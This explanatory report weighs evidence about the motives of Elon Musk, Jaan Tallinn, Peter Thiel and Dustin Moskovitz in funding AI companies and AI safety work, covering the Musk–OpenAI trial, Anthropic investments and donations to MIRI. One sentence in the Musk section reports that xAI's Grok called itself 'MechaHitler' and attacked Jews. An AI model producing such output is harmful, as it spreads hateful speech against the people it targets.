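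Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million and received no shares. OpenAI (2024) published an email from the time of its founding in which he urged his colleagues to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. Other donors gave a little over $90 million, so the promise, taken literally, left more than $800 million unpaid. The promise wasn't binding, so it is weak evidence of what he was willing to give, though Musk could answer that he owed nothing more to an organisation whose direction he had come to oppose.

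The $48 million Musk gave was less than half of one per cent of his fortune, which Forbes estimated at over $10 billion in those years. A billionaire with no fear of AI might have given as much for a good reputation or for contact with leading researchers. Tesla benefited from such contact in 2017, when it hired the OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy to run its AI work.

Even so, Musk was warning about AI long before he sold a chatbot. In 2014 he called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a Werner Herzog documentary, he imagined an investment program that maximises a fund's returns by buying defence shares and starting a war, according to Fortune (2016). He told the jury in 2026 that he had warned President Barack Obama about AI and had attended many dinners about AI safety in 2015 (*Here we are in 2026 and AI is scary smart*, 2026). David Krueger has made a similar argument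 about the whole industry to Canadian parliamentarians, saying that the fear of extinction could not be a corporate publicity stunt because researchers had held it for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed (openparliament.ca).

An observer might start out thinking it equally likely that Musk was sincere and that he was using fear to promote himself. If a sincere person is four times as likely as a self-promoter to issue warnings and give money before having an AI product, Musk's early record raises the probability that he was sincere from 50% to 80%. His warnings since 2023 don't change that estimate, because a sincere founder and a cynical one would both have made them. The fourfold figure is only illustrative, and Tesla's interest in AI is a reason to choose a lower one.

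The 80% also applies only to Musk in 2015. A person who starts warning out of fear may later continue partly because the warnings have become useful, or may stay just as afraid but become more willing to live with the fear.

### The quarrel over control of OpenAI

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they could raise as a charity. Much of the public evidence about what happened next comes from messages that OpenAI chose to release while Musk was suing it, so material that favours him may be missing. But the participants wrote those messages at the time, before anyone was preparing for a trial.

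The timeline that OpenAI (2024) published in December begins in November 2015, when Musk questioned the nonprofit structure and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. In July 2017 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, summarised a meeting in which Musk had said a nonprofit was right at the start but might no longer be. The next month OpenAI's software beat top professionals in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called the win the "triggering event" for the organisation's next step.

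In September Shivon Zilis, a go-between, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60% of the new company. That month Musk registered a public benefit corporation to serve as the for-profit. According to OpenAI, he also wanted to be chief executive and to control the board at first. His co-founders refused.

During the negotiations Musk held back funding, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman helped cover salaries. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, which he considered OpenAI's only hope of rivalling Google. He left the board in February 2018, telling staff that he planned to build a competitor inside Tesla, although Law360 reports that he also offered to keep paying OpenAI's rent. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk told the jury he left after the others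 chose the for-profit route and offered him too little equity.

Musk could have demanded control of the laboratory because he dreaded AGI and distrusted everyone else to build it, or because he hoped to own the world's most valuable company. His private emails don't make the motive clear. In February 2016 he wrote to colleagues that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year and that it was better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. He was writing about beating Google and did not mention extinction, but beating Google was also his stated plan for making AI safer.

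The emails weaken the idea that Musk objected to profit in itself, because they show he was willing for OpenAI to become a for-profit company if he controlled it. Altman, however, testified that the founders had not wanted AGI under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

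Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Musk was among the first to sign. According to The Verge (2024), xAI started work that month in the offices of X, the social network he owns, and aimed to surpass OpenAI and produce a competitive language model within three months.

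A pause on those terms would have held back OpenAI, which had just released GPT-4, while leaving xAI, which had no model, free to catch up. Musk therefore gave up nothing by signing and might have helped his new company, so his signature is weak evidence that he feared AI.

Signing the pause letter while starting an AI company doesn't prove that Musk acted in bad faith. Thousands of people with no competing company signed the same letter, and few of them can have expected every laboratory to comply. Someone who wants a pause but doubts it will happen has a reason to prepare for the race at the same time. Musk gave a safety argument for his company in April 2023, when he told Fox News that an AI built to seek the truth about the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of it. Few safety researchers find this reassuring, since an AI could find humans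 interesting and still treat them badly.

Musk's support for California's SB 1047 fits sincere concern about AI better than his signature on the letter does. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and would have let the state sue over serious harm. Musk said in August 2024 that California should probably pass it, even though xAI had raised $6 billion by then and was likely to fall under it. The bill would have burdened his rivals as well, however, and OpenAI opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

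In October 2024, while xAI was seeking billions of dollars more from investors, Musk told a conference in Riyadh that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", according to Fortune (2024). He did not say whether "bad" meant extinction.

### SpaceX and its largest customer

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at more than $1 trillion. That month Musk accused the models of Anthropic, which had just raised $30 billion, of bias against white people, Asians, heterosexuals and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'* (2026). In May SpaceX agreed to rent computing power at its data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, to Anthropic. In June SpaceX sold shares to the public at $135 each.

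Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity under the May agreements, and it accounted for about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. Anthropic's prospectus gives a possible total of $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments expected to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. The firm commitment is much smaller than that total, because either side can end the contracts with three to six months' notice.

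At a conference just before Anthropic's listing, the columnist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Musk why he was supplying a company he had once called a threat to Western civilisation. Musk replied that he had met many of its staff before agreeing to the deal, knew some of them from OpenAI, and found that they seemed principled. He added that he would end the contracts if he thought Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*.

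Musk may have changed his mind because of those meetings or because Anthropic had become a valuable customer, and the dates fit both explanations. His promise to cancel has cost him nothing so far. If he did cancel for safety reasons, he would give up about a third of SpaceX's revenue, at least until he found another tenant, and few acts by any AI executive would be stronger evidence that they took the danger seriously.

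The contracts also give Musk an interest in how fast other companies develop AI. According to Musk, Anthropic's most likely plan is to rent a further 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, and severe limits on AI are the main reason it might not need the capacity. A slowdown might help his own laboratory catch up, but it would reduce his rental income.

### What the court decided

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, and the trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by moving the nonprofit's staff and technology into a for-profit business, and that Microsoft had helped them.

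For the first claim, Musk's lawyers had to show that he gave his $38 million for a particular purpose. They relied on a 2015 message in which he told Altman that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described plans for a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy answered that Musk had attached no conditions to the money, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The defence added that OpenAI had spent the donations years earlier and that the nonprofit now held a stake worth about $200 billion in the business.

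Both sides also used the donations as evidence of Musk's motive. Musk said he had funded a charity for the public good and its managers had stolen it. OpenAI said he had backed a for-profit, walked away when he couldn't control it, and sued only after it succeeded without him. OpenAI's lawyers emphasized xAI, which Musk had started about a year and a half before suing, and called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. They also argued that he had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire OpenAI's employees for a rival business. Unclean hands is a legal defence against people who have behaved unfairly in the matter they are suing over.

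Musk asked the court to award up to $150 billion in damages to OpenAI's own nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the for-profit structure. His supporters can point out that he would not have received the damages himself, but the remedies would also have severely weakened xAI's best-known rival, so a purely self-interested competitor might have asked for the same things.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not let either side argue at length about AI safety, and she refused to let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. With the jury out of the room, she called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was complaining about the dangers of a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit company in the same field. She added that whether AI would damage humanity was a question for another trial. Musk did tell the jury that AI could kill everyone. TheStreet's *Elon Musk's 4 court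 words just changed the AI debate* (2026) contrasted this with his companies' assurances that their AI products were safe.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk argued that he couldn't have known of the breach until Microsoft's $10 billion investment was announced, shortly before the 2023 deal. The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, saying that substantial evidence supported it.

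The jury ruled only on when the time limit for Musk's claims ran out. It did not rule on whether OpenAI broke a trust or on the unclean-hands defence, so no court has decided why Musk gave the money, why he left or why he sued. Both sides claimed that the verdict decided more than this. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told reporters that the jury had found that Musk saved up his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality", said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and said he would appeal.

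Outside observers also disagreed about the purpose of the suit. Jeremy Kahn, an editor at Fortune, wrote during the trial that he had long assumed "the lawsuit itself was the whole point", whether or not Musk won (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, saw the case as a reminder of how far the future of AI depends on a few powerful people and their rivalries (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*).

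### Musk's explanations and other people's readings

Musk has described the danger of AI in similar terms for years, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he has put the risk as high as 20%. His attitude towards the risk seems to have changed more. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, he predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that he then said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the alternative, because even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it.

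The remark may have been a joke, or Musk may have been resigned to something he thinks he can't prevent. He told The Economist in 2026 that AI was moving so fast that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't", and that he had decided to look on the bright side, according to MyJoyOnline. If he believes that, his record is consistent, because he can think both that the danger is high and that his own company adds nothing to it.

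A less charitable interpretation is that he is impatient and has a high tolerance for risk. Someone who wants to witness advanced AI loses personally if making it safe takes an extra twenty years, and Musk was 54 when he made the remark. Hetzner concluded that Musk had put speed ahead of safety in trying to overtake Altman, noting that Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" and attacked Jews the day before the launch. xAI removed the posts and said it would block such speech.

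In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) went further, concluding that Musk was no longer very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs that replace them are conscious and intelligent. He also wrote that xAI's former safety team had left and that Musk had dismissed such teams as powerless and useful only for reassuring outsiders. Musk's position was that safety is everyone's job at xAI. Mowshowitz thinks Musk often says things he knows to be false, though he also thinks many of Musk's beliefs are sincere. If Mowshowitz is right, Musk's own explanations deserve less weight than his actions.

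Even if Musk was right that he couldn't stop AI, part of this criticism still applies. xAI hired researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta and set out to match the leaders within months. If the other laboratories hurried in response, Musk added to the danger he was warning about.

When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Musk wrote "Dario is right" and pointed to his 2023 post rating AGI a much higher risk than nuclear weapons, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says He's Been 'Sounding the Alarm' on AI*. He later said he agreed about the danger but was not endorsing Amodei's whole plan for slowing down and regulating AI, the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reported in *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026).

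Musk proposed that the main AI companies, including xAI and several in China, test one another's models before release. He did so at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September, according to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026). He had earlier suggested something similar to The Economist, saying that a week or two of early access would be enough and that the government should step in only if a company ignored a problem, according to Fortune. The scheme would apply equally to xAI and its rivals, which counts in his favour, but it would take each of them very little time.

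At the same summit Musk mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for warning that AI had a 10% chance of destroying humanity while asking investors how many shares they would like to buy. He said people should believe the warnings, but he found it absurd to combine them with a sales pitch. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 went further in *马斯克吐槽AI巨头*, saying the companies were stoking panic to make money. Musk accepted that the companies' fear was real, so he was accusing them of inconsistency rather than deceit.

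The same charge applies to Musk. SpaceX had sold its shares three months earlier, when it owned xAI and had Anthropic as a customer, and his own estimate of the risk was at least as high as the one he mocked. He could reply that investors were also buying a stake in rockets and satellites, but SpaceX was already earning a large and growing share of its revenue by renting computers to Anthropic.

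## Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel: similar early funding, different views

Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel both gave to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which called itself the Singularity Institute until 2013, and both invested early in DeepMind. Tallinn now expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless governments intervene. Thiel counts MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the "legionnaires of the antichrist" because Yudkowsky wants to stop advanced AI.

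### Gifts to MIRI and shares in DeepMind

Thiel, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, started giving before Tallinn. In February 2006 he offered $100,000 to match other people's donations to the Singularity Institute, and in May 2007 he supplied half of a further $400,000 in matching funds, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*. He also joined the institute's advisory board and took part in its conferences in 2006 and 2011.

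Tallinn became interested in AI risk through Yudkowsky's essays, and wrote his own software to put them in order. In March 2009 they talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport, and Tallinn stopped being a sceptic, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023).

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists Tallinn at $1,631,447 and the Thiel Foundation at $1,627,000. These totals include matching funds that a gift attracted, so either man may have paid less than his total, and the totals are so close partly by chance. MIRI also lists $3,372,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money.

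Tallinn's and the Thiel Foundation's donations to MIRI differ more in timing than in amount. MIRI classes the foundation as a past contributor, meaning it gave less than $500 in the five years before the list was updated. An earlier edition of the list counted anyone who had given since 2015 as a recent contributor, and the foundation was already missing from that group. Tallinn was in it with $1,085,447, and he has given another $546,000 since.

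The evidence on DeepMind is thinner. doc.surf's *Jaan Tallinn* names Tallinn, Thiel and Musk as early supporters and says Tallinn sat on the board, but gives no investment amounts. Google's 2014 purchase of the company ended all three holdings.

| | Tallinn | Thiel |
|---|---|---|
| Total that MIRI credits | $1,631,447 | $1,627,000 |
| Last gave to MIRI | Within the past five years | Apparently before 2015 |
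| DeepMind | Early investor and board member | Early investor |
| Main later AI stakes | Anthropic | OpenAI and Palantir |
| View of a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI | Wants one | Fears the government that would enforce it |

### The voice Tallinn hoped to buy

By April 2023 Tallinn had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, and he told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". In 2024, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, he said he invested in AI companies to have a voice in them and to crowd out careless investors, while trying not to speed the companies up. For that reason, he said, he was "always like a small investor".

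Tallinn has sometimes both invested in and donated to the same company. Fortune (2020) reported that he gave the London firm Faculty AI cryptocurrency worth about $434,000 in 2018 and $316,000 in 2020, while his investment company, Metaplanet, held just under 9% of its shares. If the gifts raised the firm's value by their full amount, his stake gained about $67,000 from the $750,000 he gave. That is too little to make the gifts a disguised investment, but the overlap shows how hard it can be to separate charity from business in his AI spending.

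Anthropic was a much larger commitment. Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company. Pokk's *Jaan Tallinn vedas 124 miljoni dollari suurust investeerimisringi* (1 June 2021) reported that Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) puts the company's value at the time at $623 million, while NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cites an estimate of about $461 million. The NDTV Profit article adds that people familiar with the deal said Tallinn did not expect to make money from it.

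Tallinn invested in Anthropic again in 2022. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* cites Forbes' estimate that he put in about $60 million altogether and now owns 1.15% of it. At the price Anthropic set for its November 2026 listing, that stake was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he paid.

Leading a company's first big round is hard to reconcile with always being a small investor, but Tallinn's influence did shrink. Even if all $60 million had been invested at the $623 million valuation, it would have bought less than 10% of the company, and Tallinn told Äripäev that later rounds had heavily diluted Metaplanet's holding.

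Tallinn also turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he thought it would be a conflict of interest and interfere with his work at the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. He instead pushed for the appointment of Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI whom he trusted to represent his worries. Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024.

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 publicly tested the strategy. Anthropic did not sign, and its co-founder Jack Clark said it was company policy not to sign petitions. A month later Tallinn told Semafor, "Plan A failed." He said people in the laboratories worried in private but publicly avoided any step that would address the problem. He still considered Anthropic the most careful of the laboratories, partly because it had held back its chatbot Claude, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be building such systems.

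In April 2026 Hsu asked Tallinn on Manifold whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay the general release of its Mythos model. "Not directly," Tallinn answered. He said that each stakeholder had less of a voice as the company grew, and that events moved too fast for someone who lived elsewhere to follow. He did not think he could make any of the companies do something it didn't want to do.

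Tallinn's conduct only partly matches that of someone who invests for influence. He had access to the founders, got an ally onto the board, and complained in public when the company disappointed him. But he declined the formal power that might have let him do more.

### Whether the money would have come anyway

Tallinn defends his Anthropic investment mainly by its counterfactual effect. If a company would raise $124 million anyway, an investor worried about AI risk doesn't increase its budget by taking part. The investment only changes who owns the shares, and therefore who can talk to the founders and who receives the profits.

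In 2025, Tallinn wrote on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI safety, that his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories Anthropic would have taken venture capital from the start. He added that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is needed more if AI advances faster.

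The point about speed can justify an AI stake even if it is no more profitable than other investments. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a dollar spent on AI safety does three units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. A safe investment doubles either way. An AI stake quadruples if progress is fast and becomes worthless if it is slow, so it also doubles on average.

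| | Good done if progress is fast | Good done if progress is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 in the safe investment | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 |
| $1 in the AI stake | 4 × 3 = 12 | 0 | 6 |

The AI stake does 50% more good because it pays out when money is most useful. The advantage disappears if the investment makes fast, dangerous progress more likely, or if the investor can't sell in time. Tallinn has acknowledged the timing problem, writing on LessWrong that illiquidity was a big constraint on his philanthropy and that investing in start-ups and giving away the gains "does not work too well" if advanced AI is very close. Anthropic's listing did not solve this immediately, because early shareholders have to wait several months before selling.

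It is therefore too early to say whether Tallinn will spend the proceeds on safety, but he has already given a good deal. In 2020 he published *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, which committed him to a minimum level of giving each year through 2024, and he has since posted yearly accounts. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written entries, he has given more than $150 million in his lifetime, including more than $51 million in 2024, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund granted $34.33 million in its 2025 round, 86% of it for AI safety. The fund asks a panel of recommenders how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and software combines their answers into grants, so Tallinn does not simply choose the recipients himself.

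Anyone can check Tallinn's yearly accounts against his pledge, but the amounts he gives are small compared with his new fortune. At $51 million a year, he would need about 300 years to give away $15.6 billion. Someone who expects catastrophe soon has good reason to give much faster once he can sell his shares. What Tallinn does in 2027 will therefore be better evidence of his motives than anything he has done with Anthropic shares so far.

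### Replies to the displacement argument

Critics on LessWrong replied that Anthropic needed credibility as well as money in 2021, because it was a new company asking safety-minded researchers to join a race that many of them feared. They argued that support from well-known safety donors (Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz) made the project look respectable to recruits, and that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting without it.

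Tallinn disagreed about the money, saying the founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better price. He accepted that pointing to "aligned" investors might have helped with early recruitment, though he was unsure. He also said he believed the founders didn't want venture capitalists' pursuit of profit to play a big part in their early strategy. This last point weakens his case, because if the founders preferred his money to a venture capitalist's, he gave them a freedom that ordinary investors would not have offered.

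Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing member of the forum, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He wrote that he did not want to signal approval of the company's plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in the company's favour. Tallinn said that he had also hesitated over the risk of signalling approval, and had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI around the time he invested. But he did not think a world in which he had refused was obviously better.

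Tallinn conceded more to an objection about groups. Suppose ten worried investors are each asked for a tenth of a funding round. Each can truthfully say that the company would replace a missing tenth, so all ten invest. If all ten had refused, the company might have started later, on worse terms or with a worse reputation. Tallinn called this a fair criticism and said his own policy was in practice correlated with Moskovitz's. Dai doubted the objection because people differ so much in temperament and belief that one person's choice may be weak evidence of another's.

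Another problem is that Anthropic became one more competitor. Tallinn had mixed feelings about this, telling Semafor that it was great to have a safety-focused company but that "this is proliferation". On Manifold in 2026, he described how such competition might do harm. He said Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had for a time hoped to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use it to make AI safer, but that the plan failed once OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI. So by his own account, Tallinn invested in DeepMind and later in one of the companies that made Hassabis's plan unworkable. OpenAI had already broken DeepMind's lead by 2021, which limits how much Anthropic can be blamed.

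Tallinn doesn't claim to know the net effect of his funding. He said on Manifold that "sign uncertainties are everywhere" in AI safety, meaning that people can be fairly sure their work will have an effect but much less sure whether that effect will be good or bad.

### Warnings that could cost him billions

Tallinn's public position has hardened as his stake has grown. In 2020 he put the chance that humanity would not survive the century at one in six. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement against rushing to build superintelligence without broad support from scientists and the public. In April 2026 he declined to give a p(doom) because he feared it could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he guessed that "we are probably like 80, 80% doomed" if he stopped working on the problem altogether. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that he changed his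 mind.

In December 2026 Tallinn told the BBC that he expected human extinction within a few years unless governments acted, and called for a worldwide moratorium on training new models, according to Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'*. Infobae's *Un inversor de Anthropic advirtió que la IA puede llevar a la* (2026) noted that he was speaking amid a financial boom in an industry he had funded. But he also described the US government's action in June against one of Anthropic's own models, which led the company to suspend access until July, as a step in the right direction.

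Tallinn has praised a government for restricting Anthropic, his largest holding, which few investors would do. If a moratorium halved Anthropic's value, he would lose nearly $8 billion on paper. On Manifold he quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to explain something to someone whose job depends on not understanding it, and gave financial interest as the most obvious reason for dismissing AI risk. His own financial interest should push him towards dismissing it too, so his warnings are better evidence of his beliefs than his shares are. That evidence is limited, though, because Forbes puts his fortune at just over $20 billion, and losing $8 billion would hardly change how he lives.

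### Thiel's turn against AI safety advocates

Thiel seems to have stopped giving to MIRI before 2015, but he continued to fund AI. OpenAI named him among its backers at its launch in December 2015, and the French magazine Causeur reported in October 2026 that he was still an investor in the company.

Thiel's attacks on AI safety advocates became widely known later, through invitation-only lectures about the Antichrist, the tyrant who in Christian tradition appears before the end of the world. RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* reports that he gave a series in San Francisco in 2025 and another in Rome in March 2026, and that newspapers obtained recordings. According to The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*, Thiel counted the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, as well as Yudkowsky,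 among the Antichrist's "legionnaires", and accused them of wanting governments or international bodies to "stop science".

Thiel's religious language contains a political argument. He accepts that people could destroy themselves with nuclear or biological weapons, but he thinks frightened people will give power to whoever promises "peace and safety", a phrase from the Bible that he treats as the Antichrist's slogan. In his view, stopping a technology everywhere would take a world government, and nobody could escape one that turned tyrannical. So he thinks fear of AI could lead to permanent dictatorship.

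Someone could accept all of this and still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Thiel's lectures show which of two disasters he fears more, but not how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is. He appears to expect less from AI than MIRI does. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he compared its likely importance to that of the internet in the late 1990s.

Douthat also raised Thiel's investments. As quoted in The WinePress' *Palantir's Peter Thiel Takes His Deranged Antichrist Lectures To The Vatican*, he suggested that an Antichrist who took power by exploiting fear of technology would gladly use the surveillance and military tools Thiel was helping to build. Thiel replied, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing."

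Causeur's *L’Antéchrist, c’est les autres* argues that Thiel's theology serves his business, since his fortune depends on unrestrained technological progress and he describes every attempt at regulation as a step towards tyranny. On this reading, his financial interests shaped his views. But some of his investments could also benefit from regulation. Palantir sells to governments, and a state that policed AI worldwide would need a lot of surveillance software. Causeur's explanation would also need to account for the years when Thiel held a stake in DeepMind while funding research into the dangers of AI.

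Thiel repeated his case at the Aspen Ideas Festival in mid-2026, after Pope Leo XIV had called for stronger international regulation of AI. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports his argument that the Pope might persuade Americans but not the Chinese, and so would slow only one side of the race. Thiel said the Pope was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists".

Tallinn partly agrees with Thiel. He said on Manifold that a company that slowed down alone would drop out of the race while the others continued. He concludes that governments need an international agreement, and he notes that Chinese officials say they are open to one. Thiel thinks that a body strong enough to enforce such an agreement would be worse than the race. They disagree mainly about whether the world can restrain a technology without creating a tyranny, which a list of MIRI donors would not show.

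### What an old donation shows

In 2012, Tallinn and Thiel each owned part of the same AI company and had given to the same small institute. An observer would have had no reason to think their views differed, and could safely have inferred only that both took superhuman AI seriously before most rich people did.

Thiel's donations to the Singularity Institute do not show that he feared AI. Yudkowsky started the institute in 2000 to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI, and by the mid-2000s it was working on how to make such AI safe. People who wanted the technology and people who feared it could both support that work. Live Forever Club describes Thiel as a believer in the "desirability" of a technological singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, and Walters reports that in 2012 he was publicly debating what he sees as technological stagnation. The institute,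 now called MIRI, has changed considerably since his gifts and campaigns for an international treaty to stop superintelligence. Thiel may have turned against an idea he once supported, or the institute may have moved away from his views, and his donations are consistent with either.

A gift also becomes weaker evidence of the donor's views over time. Suppose an observer was 80% sure in 2010 that a donor feared AI, and that such a donor has a 5% chance each year of losing that fear. After 15 years, the chance that the donor still has the original fear is 0.8 × 0.95¹⁵, or about 37%. The 5% is only an illustration, but at any plausible rate a gift from 2006 is weak evidence of what the giver thinks in 2026.

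Tallinn's later donations to MIRI are better evidence of his current views than his early ones, but they don't prove that his views stayed the same. At the 2018 Effective Altruism conference in San Francisco, he described how his thinking about AI had become more complex. By his own account on Manifold, he has since moved from supporting a few niche research groups to lobbying legislators, and then to building public demand for rules.

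It is harder to tell when and why a donor stopped giving than when and why they gave. MIRI reports receiving $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Moskovitz funds, and $5.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. An early supporter might stop giving because an institute with donors this large no longer needs the money.

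## Dustin Moskovitz: funding AI safety while holding AI stakes

Open Philanthropy has given MIRI more than Thiel, Tallinn and Tallinn's fund have combined. Nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits and was also one of Anthropic's first investors.

### How the money reaches AI safety

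The couple give mostly through their foundation, Good Ventures, and through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose owner recommends the grants. Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation, chooses nearly all the recipients. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent as Open Philanthropy in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It took its current name in November 2025. It also has a political arm, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups.

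By the time it was renamed, Coefficient Giving had helped the couple give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The largest share went to global health, but spending on AI has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Other donors now give through Coefficient Giving too, but mostly to global health, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*, so most of the AI money is probably the couple's.

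The AI grants, at about $1 billion a year, equal roughly 5% of the $21 billion that Forbes India's *Change agents* counted in Moskovitz's personal fortune and the foundation in late 2025. Musk's early gifts came to less than 0.5% of his fortune. But Moskovitz and Tuna have promised to give away most of their wealth whatever happens with AI, so the size of their giving is weak evidence of how much they fear it. Their choice between causes is better evidence. Their advisers expect a dollar spent on global health to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. By that standard, a donor who didn't believe in AI risk would be giving up a lot of good by moving money from malaria to AI safety.

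Even this choice doesn't reveal p(doom), because a donor cares about how much a gift would reduce the risk. Suppose one donor puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and thinks $1 billion would cut it by a tenth, while another puts it at 50% and thinks the same sum would cut it by 1/250. Both expect the money to reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points, so they have the same reason to give.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

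In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance work with one other director.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) justifies the grant more by this partnership than by what the money would fund. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the broader partnership in response. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also acknowledged that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, since some breakthroughs might have to stay secret.

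Few financial decisions by technology figures fit the influence explanation as well as this grant. It came with a vote on the board and a stated plan for using that vote, and it gave the donors no shares. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns any part of OpenAI today. It is much harder to tell whether the influence worked. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, two years after OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, and Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business.

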